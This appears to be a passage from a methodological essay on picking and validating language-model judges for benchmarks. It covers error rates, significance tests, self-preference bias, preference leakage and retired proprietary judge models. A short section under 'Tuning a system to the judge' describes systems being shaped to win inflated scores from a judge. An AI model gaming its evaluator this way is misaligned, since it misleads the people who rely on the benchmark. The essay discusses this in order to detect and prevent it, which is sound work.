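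In the other example, 20% of the items are positive. A finds 25% of the positives and wrongly flags 2.5% of the negatives, while B finds 20% of the positives and flags no negatives. A has the higher J, at 0.225 against 0.20, but B would need about a quarter fewer answers. J is a good default when positives are common, but a low false-positive rate deserves extra weight when they are rare.

J also stays stable only if the negatives in the validation set resemble those in the benchmark. Adding more negatives of the same kind doesn't change J, but adding harder ones lowers it. Chao and colleagues noticed that many of the HarmBench judge's false positives were on the 100 added harmless examples. Its false-positive rate of 26.8% would probably have been lower without them.

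### When one error matters more

Some benchmarks have reason to care more about one kind of error. Chao and colleagues wanted to avoid calling a harmless response harmful, even if this lowered the measured rate of harmful responses for everyone. By that standard GPT-4 was slightly better, with 19 false positives against 22, but Llama-3-70B missed four fewer harmful responses. GPT-4 is therefore the better judge on this set if a false positive is more than four thirds as bad as a miss. A builder should fix this weight before seeing the results, because with candidates this close, they could pick a weight afterwards to justify either choice.

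The scoring rule can also determine which error is worse. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges with practising attorneys on 341 pass-or-fail criteria from 45 answers to legal questions. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both matched the attorneys' majority on 87.4% of the criteria. Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4, although Gemini had the higher kappa (0.726 against 0.715) and the error shares in the paper imply that it also had the higher J (about 0.77 against 0.72).

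Their benchmark counts an answer as correct only if it passes every criterion, and an answer has nine on average. One wrongly failed criterion therefore fails a perfect answer, while a wrongly passed criterion changes the result only if the judge also passes all the others. GPT-5.4 wrongly fails about 10% of the criteria that an answer satisfies, and Gemini about 14%. If these errors were independent, a perfect answer with nine criteria would pass 37% of the time with GPT-5.4 as the judge and 25% with Gemini. Real errors tend to cluster in particular answers, so the actual losses are smaller, and GPT-5.4's verdicts matched the attorneys' on 86.7% of whole answers. Still, GPT-5.4 suits this scoring rule better. Other benchmarks that combine many verdicts into one result should also compare judges on that combined result.

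Drozdov and colleagues also gave a weaker reason, that GPT-5.4 passed 66.3% of the criteria, close to the attorneys' 67.7%, while Gemini passed 61.0%. Such a match occurs when false passes and false fails cancel, which depends on the mix of answers. With GPT-5.4's error rates, they cancel for a system that satisfies about 63% of the criteria, but a system that satisfied 90% would appear to satisfy only 82%.

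### Testing the difference between two judges

The intervals for Llama-3-70B and GPT-4 overlap almost completely, but overlap is a poor test of whether the judges differ. Both judges graded the same answers, so a hard set lowers both scores. The comparison should use only the answers on which exactly one judge is right.

McNemar's test compares two judges using only the answers that one judged correctly and the other did not. If the judges are equally accurate, each such answer is as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The test calculates how often fair tosses would give a split at least as uneven as the observed one. In the comparison by Ye and colleagues, these answers split 147 to 105 in DeepSeek's favour. Fair tosses would give a split at least that uneven less than 1% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation for DeepSeek's lead.

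The exact test is too cautious when two judges disagree on only a few answers, so for small sets Arawjo recommends a version called mid-p, which counts only half the probability of the observed split. If the judges disagree on ten answers and one is right on eight of them, the exact test gives a p-value of 0.11 and mid-p gives 0.07, both above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The test requires each judge's verdict on each answer, which summary tables don't contain. From the error counts of Llama-3-70B and GPT-4, we can infer only that exactly one of them was right on between 7 and 57 answers. They shared nearly all their errors if the number is 7, and none if it is 57. Their one-answer gap is insignificant in either case, but its margin of error depends on how often they disagreed. The 95% interval for Llama-3-70B's lead runs from roughly −1.4 to 2.1 percentage points with 7 disagreements, and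 from roughly −4.6 to 5.3 with 57.

This matters to a builder who prefers the open-weight judge and would accept losing up to three points of agreement to use it. The data rule out a larger loss if there are 7 disagreements, but not if there are 57. Chao and colleagues released the judges' individual verdicts along with the experts' labels, so anyone can count the disagreements.

Both the test and the intervals assume the items are independent. The 341 legal criteria come from only 15 questions, and a judge that misunderstands one question may get many of its criteria wrong. The real uncertainty is then larger than the formulas give. A builder can resample whole questions instead of single criteria, although 15 is very few for that.

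### How many answers are enough

The same reasoning gives the size of set that a comparison needs. Let d be the share of answers on which the two judges give different pass-or-fail verdicts, g the true gap in agreement and n the number of answers. The observed gap has a standard error of about √(d/n). To have an 80% chance of finding a real gap at the usual 5% significance level, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors wide. Solving for n gives

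n ≈ 7.85 × d / g²

If the judges differ on 10% of answers and the true gap is three points, n is 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.03², or about 870. A five-point gap needs about 310 answers, close to the size of the JailbreakBench set. A builder would need about 70,000 answers to confirm a gap as small as the one between Llama-3-70B and GPT-4. Judges that differ more often also need more answers. If they differ on 20%, the three-point gap takes about 1,740.

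As in the work of Ye and colleagues, people don't have to label every answer. In a set of 870, labeling the 87 or so answers on which the judges disagree is enough to compare the judges. Labeling a sample of the rest as well gives an estimate of each judge's error rates.

Many builders won't be able to afford enough human labels to tell their two best candidates apart. They can treat the two as tied and choose based on cost, independence or reproducibility. A set of 100 to 300 answers is still enough to eliminate a judge like Llama Guard.

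### Why the best of many looks too good

Benchmark builders usually compare more than two judges. Five models with four prompts each make 20 candidates, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 60. The top-scoring candidate is usually a good judge whose score was also raised by chance, so its score tends to drop on new answers.

Suppose a builder tests 20 candidates on 100 labelled answers, and each has a true agreement of 85%. If their errors are independent, the best score will average about 91%, roughly six points above the true agreement. Real candidates share many errors, especially when they are the same model with different prompts, so the inflation is smaller in practice. More labels also reduce it. With 1,000 answers, the best of the 20 would score about 87% on average.

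The same thing happens when a builder tunes a cutoff, such as the score that counts as a pass. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that choosing the best cutoff on a small set and reporting its performance on the same set makes the result look better than it is. The problem is probably minor in the JailbreakBench comparison, because only two of the six judges were in serious contention. Choosing between them would inflate the winner's 90.7% by at most about one point.

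To avoid this, the builder tries models, prompts and cutoffs on the development part of the labelled set, picks one judge, and then measures that judge once on the held-out part. Only the held-out result belongs in the paper. If the builder rewords the prompt after a disappointing result, the held-out answers have become development data, and the next measurement needs new ones. Arawjo notes that tools for building judges rarely separate the two kinds of data.

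Holding answers back makes the estimate of a judge's accuracy less precise. If a judge gets 91 of 100 held-out answers right, the 95% interval for its accuracy is 84% to 95%. That interval is wide, but it is still better than a narrow one around an inflated figure.

### Graded scores

When a judge gives grades instead of passes and fails, many builders report the correlation between its scores and the human ones. A correlation of 1 means that the judge's scores rise and fall in perfect proportion with people's. It doesn't mean that the scores are the same. In this invented example, people and two judges grade five answers out of ten:

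| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 | Answer 5 | Average | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | |
| Judge A | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 7 | 1.0 |
| Judge B | 4 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0.8 |

Judge A scores every answer two points too high, but its correlation with the human scores is perfect because the formula first subtracts each rater's average. If the benchmark counts seven points as a success, people pass one answer and Judge A passes three. Judge B gets the average right and also passes one answer, but not the one people passed. Judge A is better for ranking systems, while Judge B is closer on how many answers succeed.

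Builders should therefore report the average difference between the judge's scores and human scores alongside the correlation. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) does this for two small open-weight judges. Qwen2.5-7B had a correlation of 0.34 with human ratings and scored 9.5 points too high on average. LLaMA-3-8B had a similar correlation, 0.28, but scored 23 points too high. Another option is to require both correlation and exact agreement, as *Judge's Verdict* (2025) does. Of its 54 judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people, but only 27 of those reached human-level agreement as measured by kappa.

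If a judge's scores differ from people's by the same amount for every system, the ranking doesn't change. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that its panel of three judges scored an average of 0.21 points below people on a five-point scale, and argues that this can't affect the order of the models because the same panel scores them all. But the gap could still be larger for some models than for others, and an overall average can't show whether it is.

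Correlation can also be high simply because some questions are much harder than others. People and the judge will both give low scores to every answer on the hard questions, which produces a correlation even if the judge can't tell a better answer from a worse one on the same question. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes this problem for systems that use a judge to pick the best of several answers, but describes overall measures as suitable for comparing models across many questions. A builder can still check for the problem by calculating the correlation within each question.

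### From single answers to rankings

A judge that marks most answers correctly can still rank systems in the wrong order if its errors favor one system. Suppose two systems each give 100 answers, of which 60 are good for the first system and 55 for the second. One judge's only errors are passing ten of the second system's bad answers. It is right on 95% of all answers, yet it puts the second system ahead by 65 to 60. Another judge, which gets a random 20% of all verdicts wrong, would on average score the systems at 56 and 53, which is the right order.

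*JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024) was the first large-scale study of this. In it, 48 judges each scored the answers that 63 systems gave to 500 instructions. Ten language models, each with four kinds of prompt, made up 40 of the judges, and the other eight were reward models, which developers train specifically to score answers. The study then compared each judge's ranking of the systems with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers.

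They measured the match with Kendall's tau, the share of system pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. The best judge reached 0.83. Judges that did better on single answers weren't always better at ranking. Several reward models with only 8 billion parameters roughly matched much larger language models. The kind of prompt mattered almost as much as the choice of model. The list of top judges gives only each model's best combination of prompt and averaging method, so its figures are somewhat inflated in the way described above.

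Many researchers concluded from such work that a judge can be wrong about many answers and still rank systems well. Averaging a judge's scores removes random errors, but not an error that always favours the same system. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), correlations between judges and people ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 for single answers but were substantially higher for each model's average.

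Han and Kim tested the comforting idea with current judges. Five models judged 4,000 pairs of answers from nine systems, and each pair already had one vote from a Chatbot Arena user. Before the experiment, Han and Kim predicted that the judges' median kappa with the human votes would be below 0.6 but that their median tau would be above 0.8. The first part held, with kappas between 0.05 and 0.30. The second part failed. The median tau was 0.67, and the judges differed enormously:

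| Judge | Kappa with human votes | Tau with human ranking | System pairs in the wrong order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.30 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 15 |

The kappas are low partly because a single user's vote is a noisy label. Two cheap judges also beat two larger ones from Anthropic, which shows that their preferences are closer to those of Arena users but doesn't show that their verdicts are more correct. Within this group, the judges that agreed better on single answers also ranked the systems better, so agreement on single answers is still useful for choosing a judge, and a builder can't assume that averaging will make a weak judge rank systems well.

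Few builders can measure tau on their own set. Nine systems give only 36 pairs, and even with 4,000 human votes, Han and Kim couldn't tell from the rankings alone whether a judge's errors were random or favoured certain systems. A builder with a few hundred labels can instead calculate the judge's error rates for each system and look for large differences. If the JailbreakBench set had covered ten systems equally, each system's false-positive rate would have been based on about 19 answers, so only a very strong bias would have been visible.

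## Keeping the judge independent of the systems it scores

A judge's errors can favour one system if the judge is related to that system or if a developer has adjusted the system to suit the judge.

### Judges that favour themselves and their relatives

A judge shows self-preference if it gives its own answers more credit than they deserve. This is hard to measure because a strong model's answers often deserve more credit than other models' answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts an independent verdict from the judge's score for its own answer, so that only the excess counts as bias.

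Correcting for answer quality can change which judges appear biased. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four open-weight judges, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, compare pairs of answers to 194 prompts. No judge marked its own answers, but each marked answers from its own family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen answers a win rate of 62.0% and the other families 46.0%, while the Yi judge gave Yi answers 49.7% and the others 50.1%. On these figures, only the Qwen judge appears to favour its own family. But Qwen's answers were generally stronger. Judges from other families gave them a win rate of 54.4%, and gave Yi's answers only 42.1%. Measured against those judges, the Qwen and Yi judges each favoured their own family by 7.6 points.

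The effect averaged 6.7 points across the four families, and controlling for quality with human verdicts didn't reduce it. Familiarity may explain much of it. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to the judge, per word fragment, and accounting for this removed 61% of the family effect. These judges are older models, and they picked a different winner in 55% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, so current judges may behave differently.

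Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested newer models on tasks where a program can check the answer. Twelve models wrote code for 177 problems, then judged whether each program passed each of its tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen 3 235B, which showed no clear bias. Because GPT-5's failures may be harder to spot than other models', Pombal and colleagues also compared answers of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio then fell to between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups, and to zero in the easiest.

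GPT-5 judged 97% of all tests correctly, and the ratio of 20 looks worse than it is because GPT-5 wrongly passed very few tests from other models. In HealthBench's medical conversations, GPT-5 scored itself about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five judges did, after allowing for its general strictness. By the same measure, Gemma 3 4B overscored itself by 10.9 points, and Llama 4 Maverick did not overscore itself.

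Other work finds much less self-preference. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge often votes for its own wrong answer because it can't solve the question. They replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and checked whether the judge voted for it as often. Over 37,448 comparisons, the judge's inability to solve the question explained about 90% of the apparent self-preference. The rest was a preference for its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers. On a multiple-choice exam, correcting for this inability cut Llama 3.1 8B's bias from 35.5% to 0.3%, but Qwen 2.5 72B's only from 62.0% to 19.3%.

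Two studies of more recent models also disagree. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference among ten judges once it controlled for quality. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap in its own favour, but nearly every other judge also rated its work highly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how different judges ranked the same medical answers, and found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Self-preference ranges from nothing to several points, so a builder can't assume a standard correction and has to measure the effect for the judge in question.

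### Models trained on the judge's answers

Developers often train a new model on answers written by an existing one. If the existing model later serves as the judge, it may favour the new one. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this by training copies of the same small model, each on 30,000 answers from either GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B. Those three models then judged the trained copies in pairs.

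The leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate, when judged by its own teacher, exceeds its average win rate across both teachers. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. At that score, a student that wins half its comparisons on average would win about 62% when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does. For GPT-4o and Llama, the score was close to zero. But the score only reflects differences between the two judges, so it would not detect a preference they share.

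Leakage grew with the share of training data that came from the teacher, with no safe threshold. It was weaker when the judge was only related to the teacher, at 8.9% for a closely related model and 2.8% for one from an older generation. Judges identified their own students' answers at about chance level, so asking a judge whether it recognises an answer won't reveal the problem. A small classifier trained to tell the three students apart was right 82% of the time, which suggests that they had picked up their teachers' style. Rewriting the answers to remove style or formatting roughly halved the leakage between GPT and Gemini.

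Most developers don't disclose their training data, so a benchmark builder can't assume that models from different companies are independent. One may have been trained on the other's outputs.

### Tuning a system to the judge

A developer can also use the judge's verdicts directly, by training on them or by keeping whichever version of a system scores best. When Li and colleagues trained the students on each judge's preferences between pairs of answers, instead of on the judge's own answers, the leakage score was 5.2%. They ran a single round of training on general prompts, so a developer who works for months with a benchmark's exact judge prompt could plausibly gain more.

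The formula for the judged rate shows how a developer can raise a system's score without improving its answers. The hypothetical judge from the first section passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, so a system with 30% good answers scores 41%. Suppose the developer finds a style that makes the judge pass 30% of the system's bad answers. The score rises to 48%. To gain those seven points through better answers, the system would have to raise its share of good answers from 30% to 40%.

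*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) warns that a system can earn an inflated score without anyone intending it, if it uses a language model to predict what the graders will reward. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) cites a case from search research in which the judge UMBRELA became unreliable when a system and its evaluation depended on the same judgments, a problem called circularity.

### L2-Bench: a judge from the winner's family

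Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) had to choose between accuracy, stability and independence in *L2-Bench*, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in teaching English as a second language, such as planning a lesson or giving feedback. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is given a reference answer and marks each criterion as a pass or fail. Claude Opus 4.7 ranks first with 85.5%, ahead of GPT 5.4 with 84.1%.

DeepSeek V3.2 matched the human majority slightly better than Sonnet, with an F1 of 0.942 against 0.936. Their agreement rates differed by 0.9 percentage points, or about three of 326 criteria, so the two were effectively tied. Edgell and colleagues chose Sonnet mainly for its stability. In three repeated runs on 76 criteria, Sonnet never changed its verdict, while DeepSeek changed its verdict on four. That test used default settings, but the production judge runs at temperature zero, which reduces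 randomness, so the difference in production may be smaller. They also mention cost, but DeepSeek was cheaper. Choosing DeepSeek wouldn't have removed the conflict entirely, because it is also on the leaderboard, in fifth place.

To check for favouritism, Edgell and colleagues compared the two judges on the 326 criteria. They agreed on 92.3%, with a kappa of 0.764. This is good evidence that the verdicts don't depend on some peculiarity of Claude models. But the two judges can still share errors. If the published agreement figures all refer to the same 326 criteria, they imply these counts:

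| | DeepSeek matches people | DeepSeek differs from people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet matches people | 283 | 11 | 294 |
| Sonnet differs from people | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| Total | 297 | 29 | 326 |

The two judges agree on 301 criteria, and both contradict the human majority on 18 of them. If their errors were independent, we would expect about three such cases. Some of the 18 may be mistakes by the human labelers, who often disagreed with one another, but each judge shares more than half of its apparent errors with the other.

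The check's second limit is that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the answers in it. As judges, Sonnet and DeepSeek marked almost the same number of criteria as passed, so Sonnet wasn't noticeably more lenient than DeepSeek towards its own work. But if Sonnet is stricter than DeepSeek towards other systems' answers, equal leniency towards its own would be a sign of favouritism. Testing for this requires both judges' verdicts on answers from GPT, Gemini and the other systems.

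It is therefore unclear whether Opus's 1.4-point lead comes from being scored by a related judge. The criteria and reference answers leave the judge less discretion, but Pombal and colleagues found self-preference even with entirely objective criteria. However, in their HealthBench results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave itself a bonus of 1.5 points and GPT-5 a bonus of 1.9, which does not suggest that it favoured itself. Edgell and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan a fuller audit. Re-scoring all 27,000 responses with DeepSeek would cost about $54 at their listed price of about $0.002 per task, or around $1,000 if that price covers only one criterion.

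### CM-LRS: four judges, three winners

In *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, Ahuja (2026) used four models to produce 104 outputs for investment-banking tasks, such as extracting the terms of a bond from a prospectus. Four judges scored each output from 0 to 5 on seven qualities. Two of the judges were also among the models being ranked.

| Judge | Also an evaluated system? | First place | Last place |
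|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes | GPT-5.5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | No | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | Claude Opus 4.7 | Llama 3.3 70B |

Both judges that were also competitors put themselves first. This looks suspicious, but it would happen by chance one time in nine if the top three systems were equally good. Their average scores were close, at 4.31 for Sonnet, 4.30 for Opus and 4.09 for GPT-5.5, and Ahuja sensibly treats them as tied. Llama averaged 3.15, nearly a point below GPT-5.5, and the gap was large enough that Llama stayed behind the top three whichever judge was used.

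Ahuja also reads the judges' correlations as a strong sign of family bias. Across 20 combinations of system and task type, the two Claude judges had a rank correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.03 for GPT-5.5 and Gemini. The Claude figure suggests that a second judge from the same family adds little independent information. The low figure is harder to interpret because, with only 20 values, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. Judges from different families can also disagree because one of them is bad at the task, and there were no human scores to check for this.

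### What each remedy costs

Some simple measures barely help. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, hiding the models' names or removing the rubric made almost no difference to self-preference. When Li and colleagues tried to correct GPT-4's bias towards its student models, prompting and paraphrasing didn't help, but adjusting the scores with a held-out set of examples reduced the bias from 17.8 to 7.3 points.

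Using a judge from a family that isn't on the leaderboard has no drawback if it is as accurate as the alternative. But the strongest judges usually come from families that are on the leaderboard, so the builder may have to accept a weaker one. Giving each system a different unrelated judge would make the scores hard to compare, because some judges score lower than others. In Ahuja's comparison, GPT-5.5 gave scores about 0.7 points lower than Sonnet did, which is three times the gap among the top systems. Even a judge from a different family can be related to a system it scores through hidden training links.

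A panel dilutes each judge's bias. If one of five judges gives its own answers five extra points, the average rises by only one. With a majority vote on passes and fails, that judge's bias matters only when the other four are split evenly. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families was at least as accurate as its members and reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Most of the benefit came from including good judges, and less from the variety of families. The panel's members still need to be chosen carefully. Two of Ahuja's four judges were Claude models, so any Claude preference had double weight. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's composition altered 18.5% of pairwise results relative to a balanced panel. A panel also can't correct an error that most of its members share, and it requires paying for every judge and keeping several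 models available.

Running a second judge on a sample of answers is cheaper, but a small sample can miss small biases. The builder should sample answers from every system and check whether the gap between the two judges' scores is wider for some systems than for others. If the judges disagree on 7.7% of verdicts, as in L2-Bench, estimating how much this gap differs between two systems to within 1.4 percentage points takes about 3,100 verdicts per system. That is at least 170 tasks at L2-Bench's rate of around 18 criteria per task. With 300 verdicts per system, the margin would be about 4.4 points, so only a large bias would show. People then have to label some of the disagreements to show which judge is wrong.

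None of these remedies stops a developer from tuning to the official judge. A benchmark builder can forbid it, as JailbreakBench does for submissions, but honest developers then have to find another way to measure progress. The builder also can't see what happens during private development, and a developer could obey the rule but tune to a closely related model instead. Keeping some questions secret, as L2-Bench does to detect memorisation, doesn't solve this either, because a style that raises the judge's scores will raise them on new questions too.

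### Publishing the judge or keeping it secret

Anyone can audit a published judge. L2-Bench discloses its judge's model and prompt, so an outsider can run the judge on GPT and Gemini answers and supply the missing half of the favouritism check. But a developer can also run the same judge on thousands of draft answers and learn exactly what earns a high score.

Keeping the judge secret makes it harder to tune a system to it, because developers don't know the exact target. This protection is limited, since only a few models are strong enough to be likely candidates and a capable system may be able to guess the rubric. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* recommends testing the protection by asking a language model to predict the secret. Secrecy also doesn't reduce self-preference or preference leakage, and it prevents outsiders from discovering either.

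For a research benchmark, publishing the judge is usually the better choice if the builder keeps a separate check private. This check can be a second judge from another model family or a fresh set of human labels, and the builder releases it when the next version of the benchmark replaces it. Until then, readers must trust the builder's account of the private results. The builder compares how far each system's score drops between the official judge and the private check. In the invented example above, the tuned system scores 48% with the official judge, but would score 41% with a private judge that has the same general error rates and doesn't reward the new style.

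## What a proprietary judge costs in reproducibility

Outsiders can complete the favouritism check on L2-Bench only while its judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is available. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists February 17, 2027 as the model's earliest retirement date, and describes that date as tentative. When only a model's owner can run it, the owner decides how long others can use it as a judge. How much the judge's retirement limits a benchmark's usefulness depends on what other researchers want to do with the benchmark.

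### Recomputing, rerunning and extending

Readers who want to recompute a paper's published figures, or add an error margin that the paper left out, need only the file of stored verdicts. They can average the verdicts again without running the judge.

Other researchers want to rerun the judge on the same answers to check whether the published prompt produces the published verdicts, see how often a verdict changes on a second run, and try variations such as a reworded rubric. This requires the stored answers and the original judge.

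Most people who use a benchmark want to find out whether a new system beats those already on the leaderboard. To score it on the same scale, they need the original judge to mark answers that didn't exist when the benchmark came out.

| What happens to the judge | Recompute the figures | Rerun the judge on the same answers | Score a new system on the same scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes, apart from random variation | Yes |
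| Its name now leads to a different model | Yes | No, possibly without any warning | No, but the score may look valid |
| Its owner shuts it down | Yes | No, requests fail | No, requests fail |

The use in the first column depends only on whether the builder published the verdicts. Those verdicts can't help with the other two uses, because they don't show how the judge would mark anything it hasn't already marked.

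Even a better replacement judge can make new scores incomparable with old ones. The invented judge in the first section passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, so a system with 40% good answers scores 48%. Suppose the owner replaces it with a model that passes 85% of good answers and 10% of bad ones. The replacement has a higher J (0.75 against 0.70), but it gives an equally good new system a score of 40%, so the new system appears eight points worse on the leaderboard.

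### Names that lead to changing models

Many services offer an alias, a name for whichever model the provider currently assigns to it. Google switched the alias gemini-flash-latest to one model on January 21, 2026 and to another on May 19, so a paper that names only this alias doesn't identify which model was the judge.

Google has redirected even names that include a version number. It shut down gemini-3-pro-preview on March 9, 2026, and the name now leads to gemini-3.1-pro-preview. Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of the judges that Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested on exam questions, came out on August 13. Eight weeks later, on October 8, Google began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anyone who now repeats the experiment under the original name will be testing Gemini 3.8 Flash.

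A benchmark builder may get little warning before a proprietary judge becomes unavailable, as happened with Gemini 2.5. On September 18, 2026, Google restricted the 2.5 models to people who had already used them, but said it would serve them "until further notice". From then on, newcomers could not rerun a Gemini 2.5 judge. Google gave the notice on November 2, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements. Since December 1, Google has sent requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash and requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

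Firerun's *Gemini 2.5 Calls Reroute to Gemini 3 on Dec. 1* (2026), an article for app developers, argues that silently redirecting calls to a newer model is worse than shutting the old one down, because a shutdown produces an error on the first day. The same is true for benchmarks, where a wrong score does more harm than a missing one. Some redirected requests do fail, because the newer models reject certain old settings. A benchmark builder who set the judge's temperature, which controls how random its output is, may therefore get an error, while one who kept the defaults may notice nothing.

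OpenAI's current practice is easier to detect. In the forum thread *Clarification needed*, a developer asked whether the alias gpt-5-mini would keep working after the dated model it points to was retired, and which model it would point to then. OpenAI now lists the alias and the dated model together, and both stop working on December 11, 2026.

### Dated snapshots and their end dates

A dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, should always refer to the same model, which protects a benchmark against silent changes, but the provider can still withdraw it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, a year after its snapshot date. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Pombal and colleagues used in their study of self-preference, 14 months after its snapshot date.

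Providers retire models on short notice by research standards. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, and gave 61 for Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. But on October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would be retired three months later, on January 14, 2027, and did not list a reason. Peer review often takes longer than three months, so a judge can become unavailable between a paper's submission and its publication.

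The owner may keep a withdrawn model without letting researchers use it. Anthropic acknowledges that with each retirement "researchers lose access to models for ongoing and comparative studies." It has committed to preserving the weights and hopes to make past models available again, but gives no date. However, it still offers Claude Opus 3 to paying users of its chat website after formally retiring it, though the site is poorly suited to producing thousands of verdicts with fixed settings. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to run a model after its shutdown. Amazon and Google also set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, so a judge may remain available longer on one service than on another.

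A judge also includes its prompt, which builders can lose if they store it only with the vendor. OpenAI scheduled its Evals platform, where developers could set up automated graders, and its stored prompts to close on November 30, 2026. Builders can avoid this loss by keeping a copy of the prompt in their own files.

### The original judges of well-known benchmarks

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) lists the original judges of several well-known benchmarks that compare chatbot answers in pairs or grade them. AlpacaEval has 805 single questions. Arena-Hard has harder prompts, which the first version took from Chatbot Arena, and m-Arena-Hard translates them into 23 languages. The table adds three benchmarks of expert knowledge. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, uses o3-mini to compare answers with a key. HealthBench uses GPT-4.1 to apply doctors'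 rubrics, and FrontierScience uses GPT-5. The dates for OpenAI's models come from the company's current list and its older *Deprecations* page.

| Benchmark | Original judge | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | gpt-4 | Shut down October 23, 2026 |
| AlpacaEval | gpt-4-1106-preview | Shut down March 26, 2026 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | gpt-4-1106-preview | Shut down March 26, 2026 |
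| Arena-Hard v2.0 (default setting) | gpt-4.1 | Shuts down January 14, 2027 |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (official leaderboard) | Gemini 2.5 | Pro and Flash requests redirected since December 1, 2026 |
| m-Arena-Hard v0.1 | gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | Shuts down January 14, 2027 |
| m-Arena-Hard v2.0 | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | Shut down October 23, 2026 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | o3-mini | Shut down October 23, 2026 |
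| HealthBench | GPT-4.1 | Shuts down January 14, 2027 |
| FrontierScience | GPT-5 | Shuts down December 11, 2026 |

OpenAI's older list gives two dates for gpt-4-1106-preview, March 26 and October 23. A developer reported in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* that the model had already stopped working in March.

None of these judges will be available through their owners' ordinary services after January 14, 2027. The table overrepresents older and more famous benchmarks, so it overstates the problem for new ones. But OpenAI introduced FrontierScience only in December 2025, and a system released after December 11, 2026 can't get a score from the benchmark's original judge unless OpenAI provides one. OpenAI built FrontierScience and HealthBench and owns their judges, so it could in principle keep running the judges after outsiders lose access.

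The answers that these benchmarks use for comparison have remained available much more often than the judges. Arena-Hard v0.1 compares each new system with gpt-4-0314, which OpenAI also shut down on March 26, but the comparison still works because the benchmark includes that model's stored answers. Stored verdicts can't replace a judge in the same way, because each new system's answers need new verdicts.

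JudgeArena is a program that runs several of these benchmarks with any judge the user chooses. It can therefore score new systems, but Lushtaku and colleagues warn that the results aren't comparable with the published leaderboards. Both the judge and the scoring method are different. The original Arena-Hard judge wrote its own solution, then gave one of five verdicts. JudgeArena has the judge score each answer from 0 to 10 and converts the difference into a probability of winning, so an answer that scores 8 against 6 counts as about 0.65 of a win. Anyone who wants a leaderboard on JudgeArena's scale has to rescore the old systems too.

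### What the owner doesn't disclose

A proprietary judge can be hard to reproduce even while it is available. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 33 automatic methods of rating image captions. It leaves out all judges that call a proprietary model and gives three reasons, in order of importance.

Their main reason is that owners update and withdraw hosted models, so nobody can later reproduce a figure or extend it to a new set of captions. The second is that hosted services reveal only some of the probabilities that a language model assigns to every possible next word or digit before it chooses one. Zhang and colleagues calculate their scores from the probabilities of all ten digits. If a judge assigns a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8, it will usually print 7, but the weighted average is 7.4. This finer score helps to separate captions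 that would otherwise tie.

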